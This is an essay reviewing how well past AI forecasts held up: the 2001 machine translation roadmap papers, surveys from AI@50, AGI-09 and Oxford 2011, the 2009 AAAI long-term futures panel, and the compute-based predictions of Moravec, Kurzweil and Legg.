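ELSNET, a European network of language technology researchers, organized the half-day workshop. It wanted a roadmap that would describe the present, a vision for ten years later and the milestones in between. Krauwer wrote in *Introduction to the Workshop* that five of the nine papers discussed where the field should go and two dealt with the user's role. The other two covered the neglected problems of Chinese personal names and of languages with too few customers to interest companies.

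Boitet (2001), in *Four technical and organizational keys for handling more languages and improving quality*, reported that all commercial translation systems used rules and dictionaries written mostly by hand. Adding a language pair took at least 40 person-years for rough translation and at least 100 for good translation. After 24 years, the European Commission's system had 19 pairs, eight of them "almost satisfactory", while the Commission's languages formed 110 pairs.

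Boitet summed up the problem by saying that quality times coverage equals a constant. For example, the Canadian program METEO translated 30 million words of weather bulletins a year very well, but could not translate anything else.

### Writing the meaning down

Boitet's main remedy was a pivot, a representation of meaning shared by all languages. Direct translation among *n* languages takes *n*(*n* − 1) systems, or 110 for 11 languages. A pivot reduces this to 2*n*, or 22, because each language needs one system to translate into the pivot and one to translate out of it.

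Boitet's preferred pivot, UNL, represents a sentence as a graph. Each node is a concept, named by an English word with a note that distinguishes, for example, a chair to sit on from chairing a meeting. The links show relations, such as who did something and to what. Someone who noticed a mistake in the Spanish text could correct the graph, and the French and German versions would improve as well. Volunteers would build the dictionaries together, as programmers had built Linux.

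Boitet also wanted far more machine learning, but not the language models of the day, which counted how often short runs of two or three words occur. Boitet considered these much too weak to describe the structure of a whole sentence. That was true of word counts, but modern language models also learn by predicting the next piece of text, and with large networks and long passages this was enough to capture sentence structure.

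In *Blueprint for MT Evolution*, Schütz (2001) rejected learning from text even more firmly. The paper begins with the Universal Translator from *Star Trek*, which works out an unknown language from large samples. Schütz thought this made no sense, because nobody could learn a language by having a computer analyze "a huge library of communications and conversations". Schütz asked readers to imagine how little they could infer from overhearing two people speak an unknown language. The example is convincing for one conversation, but language models learn from billions of sentences, including many translations.

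For the next two to five years, Schütz recommended ontologies like those of the Semantic Web and controlled languages, which limit the words and grammar allowed in technical manuals. Schütz thought that within five to ten years, programs might generate text in many languages directly from a formal representation. Aircraft makers still use controlled English in their manuals, but machine translation improved without it.

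Krauwer called the idea behind the two papers on interaction old but far from obsolete. In Boitet's version, a program that could not tell which meaning a writer intended would ask the writer. Professional translators did come to work with machines, usually by correcting the machine's finished draft, but programs that question the writer never became common.

### What Och and Ney argued

Och and Ney (2001), in *What Can Machine Translation Learn from Speech Recognition?*, wanted programs to learn translation from examples. In the usual form of this method, a program given a German sentence *g* looks for the English sentence *e* that maximizes

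P(*e*) × P(*g* | *e*)

A language model, trained on English text, gives P(*e*), the probability that someone would write *e*. A translation model, trained on sentences paired with their translations, gives P(*g* | *e*), the probability of *g* as a translation of *e*. Nobody has to write rules, so a team with enough translated text can build a rough system for a new language pair very quickly.

AI and language researchers had unusually good evidence about how translation methods compared. Verbmobil, a large German project, had built a system that used four rival methods to translate spoken German and English conversations about appointments and travel. In spring 2000, evaluators at the University of Hamburg judged whether the translations of over 9,000 turns of dialogue were approximately correct. The statistical method got 29 percent wrong, compared with 52 percent for a method that looked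 up similar examples, 60 percent for one that filled in standard sentence patterns, and 62 percent for hand-written grammars and rules. Some of these errors came from the speech recognizers, which got about a quarter of the words wrong, but this affected all four methods.

Och and Ney expected statistical methods to become the dominant way to develop translation systems "in a few years". They were right. Google hired Och in 2004, and by late 2007 its own statistical system had replaced the rule-based software it had used for most languages.

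They also reported that errors fell by about 4 percent each time they doubled the training text, up to about 50 million words of Canadian parliamentary records. The scaling laws of 2020 describe the same kind of regularity. But they listed more data as just one of four ways to improve a system, along with better text preparation, tuning and better models, and they considered better models the real art. They expected a significant gain from adding linguistic knowledge, such as sentences with grammar marked by hand. Ney (2005) still thought linguistic knowledge would help produce better models. Google's neural system of 2016 used no such knowledge.

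Their list of weaknesses has held up better than their remedies. Statistical systems often missed links between distant words, ignored the surrounding sentences, and struggled with languages in which words take many forms. Transformers link distant words by letting every word draw on every other, and language models can process a whole document. Splitting words into pieces helps with languages that have many word forms. In each case, researchers changed the network or the way it processes text instead of teaching it grammar.

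Och and Ney also asked for shared test data, a cheap automatic score and a regular contest, which they proposed calling the Machine Translation Conference. IBM published such a score, BLEU, in 2002. A yearly contest began in 2006, and its organizers renamed it the Conference on Machine Translation in 2016.

The table compares the four positions with what came later.

| Position in 2001 | Neural translation, from 2016 | Language models, from 2020 | Verdict |
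|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled language and ontologies (Schütz) | Learns from ordinary translated text | Learn from the kind of library Schütz dismissed | Wrong |
| A shared pivot, with some learning (Boitet) | One network can serve many languages, but learns its own representation | The same, with both quality and coverage | Partly right |
| Help from the user | People correct drafts | People can explain in ordinary words what they meant | Partly right |
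| Statistical learning (Och and Ney) | Learns from paired sentences, as they proposed | Learn mostly from unpaired text, on a far larger scale | Mostly right |

The pivot gets some credit because in 2016 Google researchers trained one network on several language pairs, and it could then translate between two languages for which it had seen no paired examples. Such networks also helped the smaller languages that were a concern in one of the workshop papers. In 2024 Google used a language model to add 110 languages to its translation service at once.

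### Doubts about statistics in 2002

The workshop's participants filled in a questionnaire about the main challenges in each paper, for discussion at another meeting in Japan in March 2002 (Krauwer, *Brief report on the MT2010 MT Roadmap Workshop at the MT Summit*, 2002). ELSNET then widened the subject to all of computational linguistics with a workshop in Taipei on August 31, 2002. Its four papers included one on speech technology in ten years' time and another on why language researchers should move into computer security (dblp bibliographic record, *A Roadmap for Computational Linguistics@COLING 2002*, 2002).

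In *Area Report Machine Translation*, Blanchon (2002) reviewed the translation papers from a large computational linguistics conference that preceded the workshop. Blanchon asked whether the results were really that good, how a committee like ALPAC would judge them, and whether statistical methods were the only way. ALPAC's 1966 report had led the US government to cut most of its funding for machine translation.

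Blanchon proposed combining statistical methods with hand-written grammar and questions to the user. Statistics should be applied only after other programs had analyzed the sentence and settled its ambiguities. Language models instead work on raw text and settle most ambiguities as they go. Blanchon also suggested using different techniques for manuals, web pages and narrow subjects. A single language model now handles all three, so a funder who followed this advice would have paid for a great deal of specialized work that later became unnecessary.

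### The poll at AI@50

AI researchers as a whole were asked a much broader question. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark 50 years since the summer project that gave AI its name. The organizers polled the audience with wireless voting devices but did not publish the results. Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained some of them from the organizers for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In one question, the organizers asked for the earliest date when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

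| Answer in 2006 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

The median of the 123 answers was some time after 2056. AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, says in its *AI@50 Survey* that many of the voters were probably students, though the result is often quoted as the view of AI experts. Voters may also have taken "every other aspect" to include consciousness.

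Answers to another question in the same poll suggest that the wording mattered a good deal. Respondents estimated when people would understand the brain's mental steps well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 who answered, 44 said people already did or would within 50 years. That is about half, whereas only 19 percent expected a machine with every aspect of human intelligence by 2056.

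The question about mental steps also suggested that researchers would need to understand human thought before they could build a thinking machine. A topic on creativity in Japan's surveys was based on the same assumption. But at this conference Simon Osindero, who worked with Geoffrey Hinton, described more powerful neural networks. That summer their group published the training method that revived interest in networks with many layers.

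The five participants in the 1956 project who attended disagreed with one another as much as the audience did. John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not certain, Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off, and Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination. Based on the growth of computing power, Ray Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test within 25 years, but many people there disagreed. A language model passed a short version of the test in 2025.

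### Twenty-one specialists in 2009

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a much smaller survey with more useful questions. It covered 21 participants at a March 2009 conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. Seventeen were actively doing AI research, and six were PhD students. People who attend such a conference are likely to be optimistic about AGI, so they do not represent AI researchers in general.

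Respondents gave dates by which they thought AI had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of reaching each milestone. The table shows the median dates for three milestones, from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011).

| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | What happened by the end of 2026 | Error from the 50% date, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a third-grade school exam | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 | Language models could do this by 2023 | −7 |
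| Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | Passed with short typed chats in 2025 | −15 |
| Nobel-quality scientific work | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 | Done in mathematics in 2026 | −19 |

All three arrived between the 10 and 50 percent dates. The ranges were sensible, though very wide, but the middle estimates were too late.

Two of these grades could be disputed. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the organizers told people who asked that they meant an hour-long Turing test, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. A strict grader could wait for a convincing hour-long test. A strict grader could also wait for a discovery in physics or medicine, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and mathematicians guided some of the work of 2026. The exam milestone, which came seven years early, is the safest grade of the three.

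The fourth milestone was superhuman intelligence, which AI has not reached overall. The respondents agreed that it would not come before the others, but disagreed about their order. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes for human has to hide its superior abilities. The two milestones arrived about a year apart. Another expected that better handling of language would let a program pass the third-grade exam while it was still less intelligent than the children who take it. This describes early language models well, since they could answer exam questions but made mistakes no child would make.

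The respondents' worst forecasts were about the effect of funding. They moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year, though a typing error meant that some saw a figure of $1 billion. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that respondents were skeptical about massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and several thought big budgets would slow research down. By 2025 the largest American technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year, much of it in computers for one approach, and AI was improving faster than before.

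Their caution about funding was reasonable in 2009. Some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a costly government program of the 1980s that invested in logic-based computers and failed. Nobody yet knew of a method that kept improving with more spending, and money spent on the wrong method might well have been wasted. But they had not foreseen scaling, or they would have expected money to matter more.

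### Oxford, 2011

On January 16, 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at a machine intelligence conference in Oxford and received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 percent. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Two respondents thought such a machine was impossible.

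The median dates were 2028 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2150 for a 90 percent chance. The middle half of the answers for a 50 percent chance ran from 2040 to 2080, and one person gave the year 10,000 for a 90 percent chance. None of the median dates has arrived, so this report does not grade the survey on timing.

The respondents also estimated the chance that IBM's Watson would win at *Jeopardy!* the following month. Their median estimate was 64.5 percent, and Watson won. Philosophers were slightly more doubtful than the others, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. A single event can't show whether the respondents were well calibrated, but AI researchers had no visible advantage on this near-term question about AI.

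Respondents were asked what milestone would make them expect human-level intelligence within five years. Ten of the 24 answers named an emulated brain or a machine as intelligent as an animal such as a mouse, rat, dog or monkey. These respondents imagined AI matching animals before it matched humans. Instead, machines could write essays and prove theorems before any robot could move around an unfamiliar house as well as a rat.

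Other answers were closer. One person named several alternatives, including AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. By this person's reasoning, anyone who thinks the proofs of 2026 meet that standard should expect human-level intelligence by about 2031. Another person named an AI that can do AI research at a human level.

Müller and Bostrom asked more directly about methods in a questionnaire they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the most-cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. Respondents could choose any number of approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent. The three main ingredients of modern AI came fourth, fifth and sixth: neural networks with 40 percent, faster hardware with 37 and large data sets with 36. A deep network had just won the ImageNet contest.

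Researchers kept predicting late dates for another decade. According to figures collected by AI Impacts, 461 authors at leading conferences gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060 in a 2022 survey. In 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, 1,714 authors gave it the same chance by 2047. The surveys define human-level AI differently, so small differences between their results mean little, but 13 years is a large shift in about a year.

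### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he led with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, all well-known researchers. They included Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the 2005 desert race for driverless cars, and Andrew Ng, who would help start Google's deep learning project in 2011.

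AAAI wanted the panel to consider "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties about AI, so its members mostly assessed other people's forecasts instead of making their own. They divided into three groups, which covered long-term concerns, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in California in February 2009.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members were generally skeptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. They were also skeptical about large-scale loss of control. The long-term group proposed telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists openly called progress somewhat disappointing.

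Seventeen years later, AI does part of AI research. METR's measurements of November 2026 covered skills that matter for it, and the best models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. These measurements don't show how much the models speed up research.

AI progress is not yet an intelligence explosion, which would need a sustained run of improvements, each making the next one come faster. Progress could still level off if experiments, chips or human decisions limit it. Nor has anyone lost control of AI on a large scale. The panel gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can call its skepticism a failed forecast. But its proposal to reassure the public now looks mistaken, because the first step of the process it doubted has happened within the working lives of most of its members.

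Some members gave better advice, which was to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and distinguish different kinds. Anyone who wants to measure whether AI speeds up AI research has to do much the same. The panel also recommended research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems.

The panel did best on nearer-term problems. Its members warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI in computer attacks, though they knew of no such case. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organizations. The panel also discussed machines that appear to care about people without having feelings, long before millions of people were confiding in chatbots.

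Selman later recalled, in *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, many researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Horvitz later started a study of AI intended to run for a century, and traced its origin to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

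### Whether insiders did better

The table compares the specialists with two of the broader exercises. It leaves out weight because the specialists discussed only their own field. It also leaves out the Oxford poll and AI@50 because their main dates are still in the future.

| Exercise | Capability | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Och and Ney, 2001 | Partial | Hit | Partial |
| AGI conference survey, 2009 | Hit | Miss | Miss |
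| AAAI panel, 2009 | Partial | No mark | Miss |
| Japan's surveys of the 1990s | Hit | Partial | Miss |
| RAND, 2006 | Partial | Hit | Miss |

Specialists had no clear advantage in predicting what AI would be able to do. Japan's experts had already listed conversation, summaries and programs written from specifications. The AGI survey added scientific discovery at the highest level, but its organizers, not the respondents, chose that milestone.

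Most of the AI advances that Japan's experts forecast in the 1990s came later than predicted, while the milestones that insiders forecast in 2009 came earlier. One explanation for both errors is that progress was slower than people hoped until about 2012 and much faster afterward. Specialists who had lived through the slow years probably expected them to continue. Och and Ney did better partly because they looked only a few years ahead, at a change they were helping to bring about.

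Individual insiders were better than outsiders at predicting which methods would drive progress, but insiders polled as a group were not. Och and Ney identified learning from data as the way forward and measured how much results improved with more data. They get a grade of partial because they did not also point to growing computing power. The polls averaged the answers of such researchers with everyone else's, and the organizers' lists of approaches spread the votes thinly. In 2009 a strong majority preferred to combine many techniques, so their answer did not favor any particular one.

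Researchers favored their own approaches in the roadmap papers. Schütz's institute had developed software for controlled language, Boitet's laboratory worked on a UNL program for French, and Och and Ney built statistical systems. Blanchon, who recommended in 2002 that systems ask the user questions, had worked with Boitet on a system that did so.

The surveys show less of this. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, and Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between fields. But 46 percent of the AGI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), compared with none of the most-cited authors. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public forecasts, also suggests that AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do.

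Nearly everyone who understood machine translation in 2001 was building some version of it, so a funder could not have avoided this bias by choosing different specialists. The Hamburg test was a better guide, because outsiders had judged four methods on the same conversations. Boitet thought high-quality translation systems were extremely difficult to compare fairly, because each worked well only in its own narrow field.

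## Forecasts made from the growth of computing power

The AI researchers surveyed in 2009 mostly doubted that a huge increase in funding would bring human-level AI much closer. A few people had long expected human-level AI to arrive roughly when computers became powerful enough, and thought they could estimate the date from the price of computing. The best known were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Their personal forecasts are a useful comparison with the work of committees.

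Their calculation needs three numbers: *B*, the calculations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work; *c*, the number that a fixed sum of money buys today; and *T*, the years that number takes to double. If the trend continues, the same sum will buy a brain's worth of computing in

*T* × log₂(*B*/*c*) years

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of *B*, so it is fairly insensitive to mistakes about the brain. If the true *B* is 100 times the estimate, the forecast is early by 6.6 doublings, or ten years when *T* is 18 months. Mistakes about *T* are worse, because *T* multiplies the number of doublings.

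### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job.

- The optic nerve has about a million fibers. Each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
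- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec compared his estimate of the brain's computing power with evidence from chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about 1/30 of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison shows only that the estimate was not absurd. The estimate is for very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. Simulating every neuron would take far more computing power.

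AI programs in 1998 ran on computers that managed about 5 × 10^8 instructions per second. Reaching 10^14 instructions per second would take 17.6 doublings. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. If growth continued at these rates, computers would reach that speed in 2033, 2024 or 2016, respectively. Moravec expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach it before 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same kind of argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which made the case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033.

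Moravec correctly forecast the price of computing speed. A $1,000 graphics card of 2025 does about 5 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, and more than 10^14 of the less precise kind that neural networks use. But he wrongly expected computers to keep having about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, as they had throughout their history. The same card has 16 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less than that ratio implies.

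Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had grown a hundredfold. According to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), it was 10^12 in the 1970s, when he compared switching in brains with switching in circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13. Scaling by volume instead gave 10^14. Yet his forecast date barely moved after the 1980s, because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

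The 1998 article is also unusually accurate about how machines would become capable. Moravec noticed that early programs for reading print relied on hand-made descriptions of letter shapes, while later ones, on faster computers, learned from examples. He expected learning of all kinds to matter more as computers became more powerful. He predicted that large computers at a factory would process big sets of training data, and that the makers would copy the results into many cheaper robots. AI companies now do much the same with language models.

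Moravec also pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he expected to flood by about 2050. The National Intelligence Council expected the opposite in 2008, forecasting that robots would take over low-skilled work by 2025. Moravec was right that computers would prove theorems before they could do housework, but they also learned early to hold conversations, which he had put among the peaks.

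### A brain's worth of computing and today's models

Running a language model takes less computing power than Moravec thought a brain needed. A model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. DeepSeek-V3, a downloadable model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At 100 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone can read, it needs about 7 × 10^12 calculations per second, or 7 percent of Moravec's figure. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raises the total number of calculations but not the number needed per second.

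At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 calculations per second, a brain would do about 6 × 10^22 calculations in its first 20 years. Training AI models has taken far more. OpenAI used five times that number to train GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26, or 8,000 times the brain's total, to train its 2025 model Grok 4. Moravec had suggested that the factory's computer might be 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot. If the robot's computer matched his estimate for a brain, the factory's computer would have taken about 158 years to train Grok 4.

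The comparison is rough because a calculation in a chip differs from an event in a brain, but the gap is too large for a better conversion to close. The argument from brain power gave fairly good estimates of the computing power needed to run a capable machine and very bad estimates of the computing power needed to make one.

### Kurzweil's hits and misses

Kurzweil made the same argument with larger numbers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. Performance at that price had to double about every ten months from 1998 to 2019 to get there. In 2019, a graphics card at around that price performed about 1.3 × 10^13 calculations per second, so the forecast was more than a thousand times too high. Kurzweil's main mistake about hardware was believing that the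 doubling time kept shrinking.

The book also contains long lists of statements about daily life in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organized the nine volunteers who graded the 2009 list and later a larger group who graded the 2019 list. The nine made 531 judgments on 172 statements and counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. For 2019, 34 people made 3,078 judgments on 105 statements, and 24 of them graded the whole list. Armstrong asked them to judge the statements against the world of 2019 because, by the time of the grading, the pandemic had temporarily moved many classes and meetings online. The 2019 percentages come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to 101 because of rounding.

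| Verdict | Judgments on 2009 | Judgments on 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

*Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a separate group of volunteers graded the predictions for 2009 more harshly, judging only 30 percent true or weakly true. Readers there also pointed out that the score depends on how a grader divides the text. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though local roads would still be ordinary. A grader who treats this as two statements would count one miss and one easy hit, while a grader who treats it as one would count only a miss. The outcomes of many of the statements are also linked, because they all depend on faster chips.

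The worst failures were forecasts about virtual reality. The graders unanimously rejected five of the 2019 statements, including one that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes. One of the best statements was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil began studying rates of change because he thought bad timing was the main reason technology businesses fail, but timing was also a weak point in his own forecasts.

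His forecasts about software were more accurate than the scores suggest. For 2019 he expected people to talk to computers in ordinary language, form relationships with artificial companions, and devote most computing power to neural networks and genetic algorithms. Genetic algorithms never became important, but the rest was largely true or becoming true by 2026. For 2029 he described computers that had read everything people had written, and developers train language models in much that way.

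He also expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, and kept that date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on this forecast, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. The test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 used much shorter chats. Whether or not Kurzweil wins the bet, machines could converse on nearly any subject well before 2029. The forecast was the central claim of his work for over 20 years, so citing it is not cherry-picking.

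Most of the details he got wrong were about things people would buy, wear or install, such as displays in contact lenses and chips in furniture. Those forecasts depended on taste, comfort and manufacturing as well as faster computers, while the forecast about conversation depended mainly on computing power and software.

### Legg's range

Legg had predicted since 1999 that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he replaced the single year with a probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, the mean was 2028, and he gave a 90 percent chance that such AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

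Legg began with a chart of the fastest supercomputers of the previous 50 years and extended it to 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. The Frontier supercomputer reached that speed in 2022. Legg thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, or one of several similar methods would supply the missing part within ten years. He had also noticed a paper in which such networks trained about 100 times faster on graphics cards than on ordinary processors. He noticed it nearly three years before the winner of the ImageNet contest was trained on two graphics cards.

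Carl Shulman, who works on the future of AI, objected in the comments that to justify such a narrow range, Legg had to explain why equally capable people disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both brain research and the growth of computing, and that the ones he knew gave similar dates. He conceded that his sample might be biased. Agreement among people he knew was weak evidence for the range, though it may still turn out to be right.

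In October 2009 Legg described a scenario for the early 2020s to about 50 people in London. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that, in this scenario, promising research groups would have access to machines as fast as the later supercomputer Frontier. At the end of 2011 Legg also forecast that within eight years one system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The closest match was probably Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. It could caption pictures, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not hear.

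Legg has hardly changed his mind since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. His main forecast can't be graded until such an agent exists or his forecast range ends in 2036. He has also spent those years helping to build what he predicted, as chip engineers do when they work to meet their roadmaps.

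| Forecaster | Capability | Timing | Mechanism | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Hit | Partial | Hit | Hit |
| Legg, 2009 to 2011 | Partial | Hit | Hit | Hit |

No committee or survey did as well on mechanism as these three forecasters. Moravec's timing grade is based on the price of hardware, and Legg's on his forecasts for supercomputers and a combined system. The hits for weight mean little, since all three were writing about AI. People remember these three partly because their forecasts turned out well, so their grades are not evidence that a typical person extrapolating from a chart of computing power would have done well.

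### What the chip engineers expected

The official studies of hardware had much better information than any of the three. More than 800 people from five regions contributed to the semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). Andrew Kahng, who chaired its design group, listed the tension between "requirement" and "prediction" among the difficulties. Companies treated the roadmap's figures as targets to beat.

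*The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) closely forecast transistor density 15 years ahead. It predicted that a high-performance processor in 2016 would hold 8.8 billion transistors on 310 square millimeters, or 28.5 million per square millimeter. According to the trade article *Looking to the Future*, an NVIDIA graphics processor of 2016 had 15 billion on 610 square millimeters, or about 25 million per square millimeter. The forecast was therefore about 16 percent too high.

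The roadmap's forecast of clock speed was far too high, at 28.8 gigahertz for 2016, when fast desktop processors ran at about 4. Kahng warned in his slides that clock speed could no longer double with each generation of chips, and the design group had already lowered the projected growth rate, but not nearly enough.

A chip's power use is roughly proportional to *V*² × *f*, where *V* is the voltage and *f* the clock speed. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, which let them raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. Around 2005 they could no longer lower the voltage much, because tiny transistors leak current. Clock speeds leveled off near 3 gigahertz, as The Kurzweil Library's *Future computing boosts will need a revolution* (2010) notes. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, which compares editions of the roadmap,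 reports that the limit on power was added to the roadmap's reasons for slower growth only in 2007.

The mistake spread to other forecasts. *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, has a chart of rising clock speeds. According to its data note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, every point from 2001 to 2016 came from the 2002 update of the roadmap. Most of those points were therefore the industry's projections, plotted on the same line as measurements.

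The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that single processors were improving much more slowly, that this would not change in the foreseeable future, and that programs would have to run on many processors at once. The slowdown was already widely known in the industry. The forecast has remained correct. It was alarming at the time because programmers had written most software as a sequence of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.

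Neural networks avoid most of this difficulty because training them consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a chip can do millions of those multiplications at the same time. Legg told a reader in 2009 that energy use rises with the square of clock speed, so a chip with 100 times as many cores, each running at a tenth of the speed, does ten times the work for the same energy. Graphics processors already worked roughly like this, because a screen has millions of pixels to calculate at once.

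Two members of the 2011 committee worked for NVIDIA, so it knew about graphics processors. But anyone who took its warning as a forecast for AI would have expected slower progress, and the following year deep learning began its rise on graphics processors, which had kept improving. The 2001 engineers had organized their work around four types of product, which included desktop processors and chips for handheld devices but not graphics chips. They expected a handheld device to interpret between languages in real time by 2016, but treated this purely as a matter of processing speed.

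### Bigger budgets

Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in computing power for AI. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that developers use to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because they have spent more money. A 2010 language model from Johns Hopkins University took about 5 × 10^16 calculations to train, and Grok 4 took about ten billion times as many.

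Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, close to the total, so higher spending explains a little over three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This share is approximate because the figures cover different periods.

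On a constant budget, computing power would have grown 1.49-fold a year from 2012 to 2026, or about 270-fold in total. Moravec's yearly doubling would have multiplied it by 16,000. It actually grew 4.4-fold a year, which multiplied it by about a billion.

Moravec wrote that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial person when there were millions of inexpensive real ones, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. His argument would hold if each machine could replace only one worker, but he explained in the same article that makers could train a program once and copy it into many robots. Copying makes an expensive training run worthwhile. OpenAI, for example, spreads the cost of a model over more than a billion weekly users.

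His oldest plan was closer to what happened. In 1974 he proposed an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon program to connect a million small processors, at a cost of a few billion dollars, and then use the machine to develop the algorithms. He gave up on it by the end of the decade because no government seemed likely to pay. Companies eventually paid for computing projects on a similar scale. The largest known AI data center in late 2026, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, and Epoch AI reports that the world's yearly investment in AI equipment and buildings is approaching $1 trillion.

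### Whether hardware was enough

The obvious objection to all these forecasts is that a fast computer can't be intelligent without a good program. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough for human-level AI, and joked that the field lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins.

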